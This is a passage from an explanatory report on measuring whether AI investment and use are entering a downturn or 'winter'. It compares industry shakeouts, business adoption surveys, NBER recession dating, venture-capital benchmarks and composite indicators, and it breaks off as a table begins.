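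Under the same rules, OpenAI's purchase of IO lowers the number of AI companies by one, but IBM's purchase of Seek AI does so only if IBM counts as an AI company. Reporting purchases separately from closures would also help, since a start-up may sell itself because it is thriving or because it has run out of money.

Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf fits neither category, because Google hired key staff and licensed some of the technology without buying the company. Quid does not count licence fees as corporate investment, so its total probably left out the $2.4 billion from this deal. A start-up that loses its leading staff this way also still exists on paper until somebody buys or closes it. If such deals replaced ordinary acquisitions, the recorded number of company departures would fall even as more start-ups lost the people who built them.

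### How an industry can grow while its companies disappear

About 725 firms entered the US car industry between 1895 and 1966. New entrants peaked at 82 in 1907, and the number of car makers peaked at 272 in 1909. From 1911 to 1922 an average of only 15 firms entered each year, and by 1941 nine car makers remained, 97% fewer than at the peak. The 30% rule, applied to new entrants, would have signalled a "car winter" in about 1911, yet the market for cars grew strongly, and by 1929 car making was the largest industry in the United States.

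Klepper explains this shakeout with a model in which research favours large firms. Leaving out random setbacks, a firm's profit is:

profit = (p − c + a × g(r)) × q − r − m

Here p is the price of a car and c is the basic cost of making one, which is the same for every firm. The firm makes q cars, and m is the cost of expanding. It spends r on research, which lowers its cost per car by a × g(r), where a measures how productive its research is. The same research costs the same however many cars the firm makes, but the saving applies to every car.

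The shakeout then follows in five steps:

1. Firms do research to cut their costs, and rivals copy each improvement after a delay.
2. Large firms gain more from the same improvement. Saving $10 a car is worth $1 million to a firm that makes 100,000 cars, but only $10,000 to one that makes 1,000. If the research costs $50,000, only the large firm will do it.
3. Large firms therefore do more research, earn more per car and expand faster. Expansion is costly, so firms that entered early keep their head start.
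4. As total output grows, prices fall closer to the basic cost. New firms need increasingly productive research to make a profit, until even the best potential entrants stay out.
5. Existing firms continue to leave, starting with the latest and least capable entrants, and the survivors take a growing share of the market.

The demand curve stays fixed in the model, so the shakeout can happen without customers losing interest. The car industry became more concentrated, as the model predicts. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's output in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler made more than 80%.

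Klepper also tested the model against firms' survival. Early and late entrants had similar survival rates for about seven years, after which the earliest entrants had the highest rate. He argues that this counts against theories in which a single event causes the shakeout, because those theories predict an advantage for early entrants only while they are young.

A single event may still explain shakeouts in other industries. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* traces one among US tyre makers in the 1920s to the invention of the Banbury mixer in 1916. Firms that failed to adopt new technology left, and car sales do not seem to explain their departure. According to the Open University's *Live fast, die young*, the number of personal computer firms peaked at 286 in 1987, and most firms left at around the time the product became standardised. None of these explanations depends on falling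 demand.

### Consolidation or winter?

Improving a general-purpose AI model costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the largest developers can spread the cost over the most users. The largest of Klepper's car makers had a similar advantage, so a shakeout among developers of these models would be unsurprising.

Even if many model developers closed, the usual company count would barely change. Klepper's model describes firms that make the same product, while Quid's 3,499 companies sell products as different as legal software and robots. If 20 of 40 model developers closed, for example, they would be a tiny share of the thousands of companies in the database. Separate counts for model developers and for companies that build products on top of their models would be more useful.

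The success of AI could also shrink the second group. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Start-ups selling such products might close because their customers were using more AI.

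The table shows how consolidation and a winter would probably differ.

| | Consolidation | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Falls, mostly among recent entrants | Falls, including among established companies |
| Output | Grows | Stagnates or falls |
| Prices | Fall because costs fall | May fall because demand is weak, or rise because investors stop covering losses |
| Investment | Falls for new companies but holds up at the leaders | Falls for both |

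Output most clearly distinguishes a consolidating industry from one facing weaker demand. Prices alone are a poor test because they can fall in both cases. If customers use more AI as prices fall, lower costs are the likely cause, but if they use less, demand has probably weakened. By this test, the AI vendors of 1988–1993 look more like a consolidating industry, since their revenue more than doubled while individual firms came and went.

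### Businesses that use AI

Surveys and spending data put the share of businesses that use AI between 25% and 89%. The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The survey asks whether the business has used AI in the last two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In the survey covering the second half of October 2026, 25.0% said yes, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

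About a third of that increase came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", which excluded uses such as marketing and accounting. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). If the bureau went back to the old question, the rate might fall by about 40% even if no business stopped using AI.

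The highest figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose survey found that 88% of respondents' organisations used AI in 2025 and 89% in 2026. Company size explains part of the gap between these figures and the Census Bureau's, because the Bureau counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. But size cannot explain most of the gap, because in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI.

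Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks about each, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. Based on the pattern in European countries, the St. Louis Fed estimated that 34% of US firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice the 17% that the Census Bureau found.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers. McKinsey's 2026 online survey had 1,719 participants in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Tinkoff and colleagues weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy, which does not correct for having too many large companies. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

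Two other measures fall in between. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, based on data from the company-card issuer Ramp. Payment data don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they miss free tools, and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

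| Measure | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau, US firms, October 2026 | 25.0% |
| Census data weighted by employment, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp, businesses paying for AI, September 2026 | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 69% |
| McKinsey, organisations worldwide, 2026 | 89% |

### False alarms in the surveys

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to be slipping, from about 14% to 12%. Under the survey's broader question, Willison found that use in the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The earlier dip was probably noise, though the change of question prevents a direct check. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so consecutive surveys cover different businesses, and an average of six surveys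 is more reliable than any single survey.

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with President Trump's order. The question still mentions the old name, but Giella notes that "superintelligence" usually refers to hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, so the owner of a shop with a chatbot might reasonably answer no.

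The new term seems to have had little effect on the share answering yes, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and then 25.0% after it. The share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, but International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) cautions that nobody has established that the new term caused the rise.

McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI adoption. In 2017 an organisation counted as an adopter if it used AI at scale or in a core part of its business. Since 2025 it has needed only to use AI regularly in at least one function. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the reported adoption rate fell from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2022, with a change of definition in 2020. Corporate AI investment reached a record in the middle of that decline.

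### Is falling use stronger evidence?

A sustained fall in use, measured with the same survey question throughout, would be stronger evidence of a winter than a fall in the number of start-ups, because consolidation can explain why there are fewer companies but not why customers would stop using their products. A 30% fall in the Census rate, from 25.0% to 17.5%, would only return it to about its November 2025 level, but it would mean that many businesses had tried AI and given it up.

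Stable use of AI by businesses would be much weaker evidence that there was no winter, because businesses can keep using the systems they have while investors and governments stop paying for new ones. Most Fortune 500 companies used AI in 1993, which is usually given as the end of the second winter.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much a business uses AI. A company that cuts the number of employees with AI subscriptions from 1,000 to ten still answers yes. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so use could shrink without changing the adoption rate. Spending per business would show a decline sooner, but it can also fall because AI becomes cheaper. In the McKinsey survey, the share of organisations using AI at scale (44% in 2026) would probably be a better indicator than the share using it at all (89%).

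The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which might give an earlier warning. In the survey data from November 2025 to January 2026, 22% expected to use it, and just under 22% were using it in July 2026. One accurate forecast during a boom doesn't show that businesses would foresee a downturn, but if the share expecting to use AI fell below the share already using it, more businesses would be planning to stop than to start.

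## How can an AI downturn be told apart from an ordinary business cycle?

The simplest method is to compare investment in AI companies with investment in other start-ups. If both fall by about the same proportion, the cause is probably something they share, such as higher interest rates. By this comparison, the fall in AI investment between 2021 and 2023 was part of a wider slump in venture capital, and AI did better than the rest of the market. The comparison is harder in 2026 because most US venture capital now goes to AI.

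### How economists date recessions

In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a fall in economic activity that is marked (depth), affects much of the economy (diffusion) and lasts more than a few months (duration). A decline must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The recession of early 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because it was so deep and widespread.

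The committee mainly uses six monthly series, including employment, real personal income and industrial production, and has no fixed formula for weighting them. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall describes the basic problem that the series turn at different times. The committee rejects the popular rule that a recession means two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. That rule would count very small declines and would have missed the 2001 recession.

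The committee waits to announce a turning point until it is sure and the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions. The table shows how many months passed between each turning point and its announcement.

| Recession | Delay in announcing the start | Delay in announcing the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5 months | 12 months |
| 1981–1982 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1990–1991 | 9 months | 21 months |
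| 2001 | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2007–2009 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 2020 | 4 months | 15 months |

In 1991 and 2020, the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee announced that a US recession had begun after it was already over. Because it waits, the committee has never had to change a date since it was founded in 1978. If a recession had begun in November 2026, a delay similar to past ones, of four to 12 months, would put the announcement between March and November 2027.

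Bry and Boschan (1971), in *Programmed Selection of Cyclical Turning Points*, turned much of NBER's practice into a computer procedure that finds the peaks and troughs of a single monthly series:

1. Replace extreme months, meaning those very far from a smoothed version of the series.
2. Take a 12-month moving average and mark each month that is higher, or lower, than the five months on either side. Peaks and troughs must alternate.
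3. Look for the matching turning points in two less heavily smoothed curves, and then in the original data.
4. Discard turning points within six months of either end of the series, full cycles shorter than 15 months, and single rises or falls shorter than five months.

The procedure was demonstrated on US coal production from 1914 to 1938, where its first step replaced three months distorted by strikes. It sets no minimum depth for a contraction, because a suitable minimum would differ from one series to another. A long, shallow dip can therefore count as a contraction even if it is much smaller than a 30% drawdown.

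### What carries over to AI

The NBER dates the end of a recession to when activity stops falling, even if activity is still far below its old level. US employment, for example, did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014, almost five years after the recession of 2007–2009 ended. Applying the same convention to conference attendance would settle part of the argument about when the second AI winter ended, by dating its end to about 1999 rather than the early 2010s.

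The procedure for finding turning points works less well for AI, because most AI series are annual. US recessions between 1945 and 2020 lasted an average of 10.3 months, according to NBER, so an annual series can hide most of one. Suppose AI investment runs at $10 billion a month, drops to $5 billion a month in July of year 2, and returns to $10 billion ten months later. The annual totals are $120 billion, $90 billion and $100 billion. The annual series shows a fall of only 25%, which is too small to trigger the 30% rule, even though monthly investment fell by 50%.

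Estima's *BRYBOSCHAN Procedure* describes software that includes a quarterly version of the Bry-Boschan method, which Don Harding and Adrian Pagan published in 2002. It usually marks a peak when a quarter is higher than the two before it and the two after it. Worldwide venture capital meets that condition in the first quarter of 2026, when KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) reported that it passed the previous record of $210.8 billion from late 2021. But a few very large rounds produced the 2026 peak, so a procedure that replaces extreme values might treat OpenAI's $122 billion as an outlier and remove the peak.

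AI has also had too few downturns to base the rules on. NBER has dated more than thirty recessions since 1854, and its 15-month minimum for a cycle reflects that experience. AI is conventionally said to have had two winters, and historians dispute the first.

Another difficulty is that rapidly growing industries often "skip" contractions that affect the rest of the economy, as Bry and Boschan note. They suggest looking for cycles in the growth rates of such industries instead. For AI, this method would count a slowdown from 100% growth to 10% as a downturn, though hardly anyone would call it a winter. Growth rates also fluctuate more than the original series and peak earlier.

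### AI against the rest of venture capital

Venture capital for companies outside AI is a better benchmark for AI investment than official recession dates. AI investment fell after 2021, but the latest recession in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* ended in April 2020. A test based on recession dates would therefore have attributed the fall to problems specific to AI, even though start-ups of every kind were losing funding.

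Two measures use this benchmark. AI's share is AI venture capital divided by all venture capital. The excess change is the part of the change in AI investment that the rest of the market does not explain:

excess change = change in ln(AI) − β × change in ln(non-AI)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a halving (−0.69) and a doubling (+0.69) count as changes of equal size. Beta (β) measures how strongly AI investment normally responds to the rest of the market. If β is 1, the two normally move in proportion, and if β is 2, a change of 0.1 in the log of non-AI investment normally goes with a change of 0.2 in the log of AI investment. A negative result is an excess fall, meaning that AI investment did worse than expected given the change in the rest of the market.

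The figures below are PitchBook's worldwide totals in billions of dollars, from GamesBeat's *Global VC investments rose 5.4% to $368.5B in 2024*. Each non-AI figure is the overall total minus the AI total.

| | 2021 | 2023 | Change | Change in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All venture capital | 751.5 | 349.4 | −54% | −0.766 |
| AI | 140.2 | 86.3 | −38% | −0.485 |
| Non-AI | 611.3 | 263.1 | −57% | −0.843 |
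| AI's share | 18.7% | 24.7% | | |

With β set to 1, the excess change is −0.485 + 0.843 = +0.358. Converted back from logarithms, this means AI companies received 43% more in 2023 than if their funding had fallen in proportion to that of other start-ups. For each dollar that other start-ups received, AI companies received 23 cents in 2021 and 33 cents in 2023.

US figures give almost the same result. The next table, also in billions of dollars, uses totals from the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) and AI shares for 2024 and 2025 from NVCA (2026), the US venture capital industry's association.

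| | AI | Non-AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 121 | 237 | 34% |
| 2022 | 84 | 153 | 36% |
| 2023 | 71 | 96 | 42% |
| 2024 | 110 | 106 | 51% |
| 2025 | 209 | 110 | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | 356 | 57 | 86% |

Between 2021 and 2023, US venture investment fell by 42% in AI and by 60% elsewhere. If AI investment is assumed to move in proportion to the rest of the market (β = 1), it ended 45% above the level expected from the fall elsewhere.

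Databases differ on whether AI investment fell in 2023. Crunchbase recorded a 9% rise in AI funding and a 38% fall in all venture funding, according to Tech Brew's *AI is still a ray of hope in a dismal startup market* (2024). PitchBook's *Q4 2023 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (2024) shows AI investment falling by about 5%. By either measure, AI did far better than venture capital as a whole, which S&P Global recorded as falling 40%.

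The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses data from the firm Preqin, shows a much deeper fall. AI venture capital dropped by 52%, from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023. Measured by venture capital, that would meet the 2023 forecaster's definition of an AI winter, a 50% fall in annual investment. The OECD's totals also imply that AI's share of venture capital fell from about 32% in 2021 to 30% in 2022, so AI may have done slightly worse than the market at first.

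### How much depends on beta

The result for 2021–2023 changes sign at a β of 0.58, where AI did exactly as well as the market implied. With β at 0.5, AI did 6% worse than expected, and with β at 1.5, it ended at more than twice the expected level.

The usual way to estimate β is to plot past changes in AI investment against changes in the benchmark and take the slope of the best-fitting line. Ideally, all the data come from before the episode being studied. Comparing PitchBook's worldwide AI figures for 2018 to 2021 with all US venture capital gives a slope of about 0.9. This estimate is crude because it uses only three yearly changes and a benchmark that covers only the US and includes AI.

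The four yearly changes from 2021 to 2025 in the US table give a slope of about 1.5, or between 1.3 and 1.8 if any one of them is left out. These years include the fall itself and an AI boom that other start-ups hardly shared, so the slope is a poor guide to AI's normal response to the market. Still, all of these estimates are above 0.58. A β of 1 is a reasonable default while there is so little data, and a fixed value keeps anyone from adjusting it afterwards to get a preferred answer.

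A more serious weakness is that the formula does not allow for trend. If AI investment normally outgrew the rest of the market by 20% a year, it should have been 44% ahead after two years. The 43% lead in 2021–2023 would then mean that AI had only kept up its usual lead while the market shrank. That would be less impressive than the figure suggests, but still not an AI winter.

These adjustments only help to decide what caused a fall. They don't change its effect on AI companies: a start-up that couldn't raise money in 2023 and closed had still closed, whether the cause was AI or interest rates. The adjustments therefore matter most under a definition of an AI winter that takes cause into account.

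### What interest rates explain

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Higher rates sharply reduce what investors will pay for start-ups, because most of a start-up's expected profits lie years ahead. Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $100 million in ten years. If they require a return of 10% a year, they will pay $39 million for it today. If they require 15%, they will pay $25 million, or 36% less, although their expectations of the company have not changed.

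Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024) linked the fall in funding to lower valuations and rising interest rates, but other conditions also changed. PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2023 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2024) called political risk abroad, which grew after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the biggest change for the industry since early 2022. The OECD notes that the pandemic had inflated the 2021 peak by drawing money into remote work and telemedicine. The benchmark removes all these influences to the extent that they affected AI and other start-ups equally, so it cannot show how much of the fall was due to interest rates.

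Interest rates also cannot easily explain why AI did better, since AI companies faced the same rates as everyone else. ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, had only a modest direct effect in 2023. According to the OECD, venture capital for generative AI companies rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023. Without that increase, AI venture capital would have fallen 57% from its 2021 level instead of 52%. Enthusiasm about ChatGPT may also have helped other AI companies, but these figures would not show that.

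### Was the dot-com bust an "internet winter"?

The collapse of internet companies after 2000 is the best-known case of investment in a technology falling while its use grew. US venture investment fell from roughly $105 billion in 2000 to roughly $20 billion in 2003. Telephone and cable companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and US network investment roughly halved over the same years. The share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005.

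The 2001 recession explains little of the fall in venture investment. It lasted eight months, from March to November, which NBER describes as somewhat shorter than the postwar average. Technology shares had peaked a year before it began, and venture investment kept falling for more than a year after it ended. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001 and to 1% by the middle of 2003. If expensive credit had been the main problem, venture investment should have started to recover in 2002.

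The years after 2000 were a winter for internet investment, even though internet use kept growing. An AI winter is a fall in funding, work and interest, and the internet industry had much of that. Funding and construction collapsed, and the number of students starting computer science degrees halved by 2006. The commenter who raised this case against the 2023 forecaster's definition thought that growing use ruled out a winter. But that reasoning would cast similar doubt on the second AI winter, of 1987–1993, because sales of AI software more than doubled between 1988 and 1993.

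The dot-com case also shows how the wrong benchmark can hide a bust. Internet companies received so much of the venture capital invested in 2000 that their collapse pulled down the total, so they would have seemed to do only moderately worse than the venture capital market as a whole. The collapse was enormous compared with the change in the US economy, which barely shrank.

### When AI is most of the market

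AI's share of US venture capital was 86% in the first half of 2026, so comparing AI investment with the total now mostly compares it with itself. This makes a collapse in AI look much more like a general downturn than it would have in 2021, when AI's share was 34%. Suppose AI investment halves and other investment stays the same. With a 34% share, the total falls by 17%, and AI investment falls by 40% relative to the total. With an 86% share, the total falls by 43%, and AI investment falls by only 12% relative to the total.

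How much this distorts the benchmark depends on which estimate of AI's share is used. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at just over a quarter of worldwide venture capital in 2025, while the OECD puts it at 61%. If AI investment halved, total venture capital would fall by about 13% on Bain's estimate and about 30% on the OECD's.

The rest of the economy has the same problem, though to a lesser degree. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only about 4% of GDP. That category is wider than AI, and the calculation does not subtract imported equipment, so it overstates AI's contribution. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related shares had produced 75% of the return on the S&P 500 index of large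 US companies since ChatGPT's release.

An AI bust could cause a recession. The five largest technology companies plan to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026, equal to about 2.5% of US GDP. If they halved that investment, with three-quarters of the cut falling in the United States and half of the US portion coming out of imports, US output would fall directly by about $150 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. Falling share prices could have a larger effect. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy about $20 trillion of American households' wealth and cut GDP growth by about two percentage points.

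A test that discounts any fall in AI investment during a recession would detect a mild AI downturn that left the economy unharmed, but miss one severe enough to cause a recession.

### Taking AI out of the benchmark

Leaving AI out of the benchmark, as the formula above does, solves the arithmetic problem, but it works less well if an AI downturn spreads to other sectors. PitchBook and NVCA (2026) warn that the venture market's reliance on a single theme raises the risk of a broad correction if AI disappoints. For example, investors who lose money on AI may have less to put into biotechnology. If AI investment fell by 60% and investment in other start-ups fell by 40% as a result, the formula with β at 1 would give an excess fall of only 33% and attribute the rest to the market.

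The non-AI group is also becoming smaller and less typical as companies add AI to their products. A software company that does so moves into the AI group, which raises measured AI investment and lowers the non-AI benchmark without any new money. In a downturn, companies that stopped describing themselves as AI companies would have the opposite effect.

Another limit of a benchmark is that it removes the effect of the wider market but not the effect of a few enormous deals. US totals from Dominguez imply that AI start-ups raised about $71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down 60% from a quarterly average of $178 billion in the first half of the year. Other start-ups raised about $32 billion, up 14% from $28 billion. The formula gives an excess fall of 65%, which looks like a severe downturn specific to AI, only because the first-half average includes the five giant deals of the first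 quarter and Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second. Without those six deals, AI start-ups raised about $48 billion a quarter in the first half, less than in the third quarter.

Private equity, which mostly buys established companies, could serve as a second benchmark. US private equity deal value fell by 14.1% in the third quarter of 2026, and the industry faced geopolitical uncertainty and possible interest rate rises (Garfinkle, 2026, *U.S. private equity deal value was down 14.1% in Q3, PitchBook says*). A fall of that size suggests that conditions were worsening outside venture capital too, but it could explain only a small part of the fall in AI.

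### Comparing countries

A worldwide rise in interest rates should reduce AI investment in many countries at once, while a domestic problem should reduce it in only one. In 2025, private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe, according to Stanford HAI. Such uneven growth makes easier credit around the world a poor explanation for the US boom.

Comparing countries would be less useful in a bust, because they share investors. In 2025, US investors supplied about 56% of the AI venture capital whose origin the OECD could identify. If they lost money at home, they would probably invest less in London and Paris, and a US downturn would look like a global one. Small countries' figures also depend on very few deals. Three deals made up about half of the AI venture capital that British companies received in 2025.

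### Which fell first, and what recovered

The order in which indicators fall can help to show whether an AI downturn caused a recession or resulted from one. If AI investment falls while employment and non-AI investment are still growing, and a recession follows, the AI downturn is more likely to be the cause. The dot-com bust fits this pattern. If credit tightens first and every kind of investment then falls, an ordinary cycle is more likely.

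The order of events does not prove what caused a downturn, because investors act on what they expect. Worldwide venture capital peaked in the last quarter of 2021, before the Federal Reserve's first rate rise in March 2022. Higher rates could still have caused the fall, because investors already knew they were coming. Annual data often cannot show which came first.

Recovery provides better evidence. If AI investment falls when credit tightens and recovers when credit eases, the business cycle probably caused the fall. If it stays low after credit has eased, as internet investment did in 2002 and 2003, investors have probably lost confidence in the industry. The drawback is that this evidence takes time to appear. In the dot-com case, it became clear only about two years after the fall began.

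After 2023, AI investment recovered with little help from lower interest rates. In the United States it rose by 55% in 2024, although the Federal Reserve did not start cutting rates until September. Non-AI investment rose by only 11% that year and was still less than half its 2021 level in 2025. In early 2026 investors expected no further rate cuts that year, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), yet five companies raised $195.6 billion in a single quarter. The *Venture Monitor* attributes the high valuations of 2021 to low rates and today's to expectations about AI.

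AI may depend more on credit in the next downturn than it did in the last one, because data-centre companies now borrow heavily. Higher interest rates could then stop construction even if customers wanted more AI than ever. If building resumed once rates fell, that would point to an ordinary credit cycle.

### Export controls and other policy shocks

A change in government policy can reduce AI investment even without an economic downturn or a loss of faith in the technology. US controls on exports of advanced chips make it harder for Chinese companies to train AI systems, and political tension keeps American investors away. GamesBeat's report on 2024 attributes the decline in Chinese venture deals to both China's weak economy and tensions with the US government. A year later, GamesBeat reported that funds focused on China were still struggling to raise money across borders, partly because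 of diverging policies.

Policy shocks are easier to identify than most causes because they have a date and affect some companies more than others. Suppose that in the year after new export controls, investment falls by 50% in Chinese AI companies and by 20% in other Chinese start-ups. By the benchmark method, Chinese AI has done 38% worse than the other start-ups. If AI investment elsewhere has kept pace with investment in other start-ups, the shortfall is specific to Chinese AI, and the controls are the most likely cause. If AI has also done 38% worse elsewhere, the controls explain little of the shortfall, and AI investment is weak in general.

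The OECD found that AI's share of venture capital has grown more slowly in China than in other countries, largely because Chinese venture capital investors put more money into non-AI areas such as energy and raw materials. Chinese AI therefore looks weak by this measure even if AI investment has not fallen. Export controls may also lead the Chinese government to spend more on domestic chips and AI companies, but this spending would mostly not be included in venture capital figures.

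The US defence cuts around 1990 were a policy shock, and AI was unusually exposed because most of its federal research money came from the military. Comparing AI with other military research would help separate the effect of the shrinking budget from a loss of confidence in AI. If many governments restricted AI at once, though, there would be no unaffected group to compare it with.

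## How can the indicators be combined into one test?

Analysts can average the indicators into one index, count how many are falling, or require a set number of them to cross a threshold. Averaging works badly for AI because investment varies so much more than the other series that it dominates the average. A threshold rule works better. Under the rule built below, neither 2021–2023 nor late 2026 qualifies as a winter. The rule can't classify the two conventional winters because most of the data it requires do not exist for those years.

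### Averaging the series

A composite index combines several series into one number. Adding the raw figures gives the largest series the most weight. Suppose capital expenditure rises from $800 billion to $880 billion, while private investment halves from $345 billion to $172 billion and research grants halve from $4 billion to $2 billion. The total falls by only 8%. If each series is instead scaled to start at 100, they end at 110, 50 and 50, and their average falls by 30%.

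The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes several other ways to put series on a common scale. One is the z-score, which subtracts a series' average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. Another is min-max scaling:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

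Extreme values distort both, and AI investment has had some. With data up to 2023, min-max scaling gives corporate AI investment a score of 1.00 in 2021 and 0.54 in 2023. Adding the record 2025 figure lowers those scores to 0.61 and 0.33. The fall between the two years shrinks from 0.46 to 0.28, even though the investment figures for those years haven't changed.

The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* suggests handling outliers by winsorisation, which replaces an extreme value with the next highest one. For AI investment, that would mean replacing the 2025 figure of $582 billion with the 2021 figure of $361 billion. If investment later fell back to $361 billion, the adjusted data would not show the 38% drop.

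The designer must also choose weights, even if they are equal, and the OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements". An index that gives equal weight to private investment, capital expenditure, Nvidia's revenue, grants and doctoral entry puts 60% of its weight on three series that the same money can pass through. Checking for correlation helps to find such double counting but does not prove it. In the handbook's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 but might still measure different things.

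In any average, a rise in one series can also offset falls in the others. A geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them, reduces this effect but does not remove it.

### Counting how many are falling

A diffusion index is the share of series that are rising or, for a winter test, falling. It ignores the size of each change, so no single series can dominate it. A quorum rule also counts series, but only those that have fallen by at least a set amount. The table compares the methods on two invented cases, each with five series that start at 100.

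| Method | One series triples, four fall by 40% | All five fall by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Up 8% | Down 5% |
| Geometric mean | Down 17% | Down 5% |
| Diffusion index | 80% falling | 100% falling |
| Series down at least 30% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The simple average misses a collapse in four of the five series, while the diffusion index gives its strongest possible reading for a trivial decline. The quorum rule handles both cases sensibly, but it counts a fall of 29% as no fall.

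The Conference Board, a US business research group, has a recession rule that tests both how widespread a decline is and how large. The rule uses an index of series that tend to turn before the wider economy, such as new orders and share prices. In The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*, the rule requires most of the components to be weakening and the index to have fallen by more than 4.4% over six months. Its later *US Leading Indicators* (2025) gives the threshold as an annualised fall of 4.1%.

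This rule is fast because its data are monthly, but its recent record is poor. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in September* (2024) reported a recession signal, though it added that the economy might only slow. The Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in June* (2025) reported a signal for the third month in a row. NBER has not dated a recession since the one in early 2020, so both signals look like false alarms.

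### Breaking a scenario into forecasts

A test can also look ahead. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, set out a method for judging whether the world is moving towards a broad scenario. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One of their scenarios for 2025 combined rising tension between the United States and China with a declining AI industry that relied more on defence money. The method has five steps:

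1. Break the scenario into predictors, the trends that would lead to it, such as falling commercial investment in AI research.
2. Find metrics for each predictor. For commercial investment, they used big technology companies' revenue, private fundraising by technology companies and job postings for machine learning.
3. Collect past values of each metric and ask a crowd of forecasters for future ones.
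4. Subtract a projection of the past trend from the crowd's forecast. The difference is the "trend departure".
5. Divide each departure by the projection's confidence interval, the range in which the trend would normally put the value, and average the results.

The three metrics for commercial investment scored 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the crowd expected slightly more investment than past trends implied. This was evidence against a decline, and private AI investment nearly doubled the next year.

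Changing the weights raised the average of four metrics of US–China tension from 0.6, when all four counted equally, to 0.8, when trade counted for half. Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into a single score for each scenario, because they thought this would magnify errors without adding insight.

The method is better suited to early warning than to defining a winter. If a series that usually grows by 50% a year grows by only 10%, it falls far below its trend without shrinking. Dividing by the confidence interval also lowers the scores of volatile series. US–China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection and scored 1.5. The forecast gap for 2021 was larger, at $142 billion, but scored only 0.9 because the unusual 2019 result had widened the interval. AI investment has been so volatile that even a halving might score lower than a modest fall in doctoral entry.

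After the first 16 of these questions resolved, CSET checked the crowd's forecasts and found early signs that the crowd could spot departures from trend. The check did not test whether the averages predicted a scenario.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration that nobody uses in practice. It requires a fall in investment and in at least two of four other series. It measures each fall from the highest earlier year and adjusts dollar amounts for inflation using US consumer prices.

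| Condition | Series and source | Threshold | When the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
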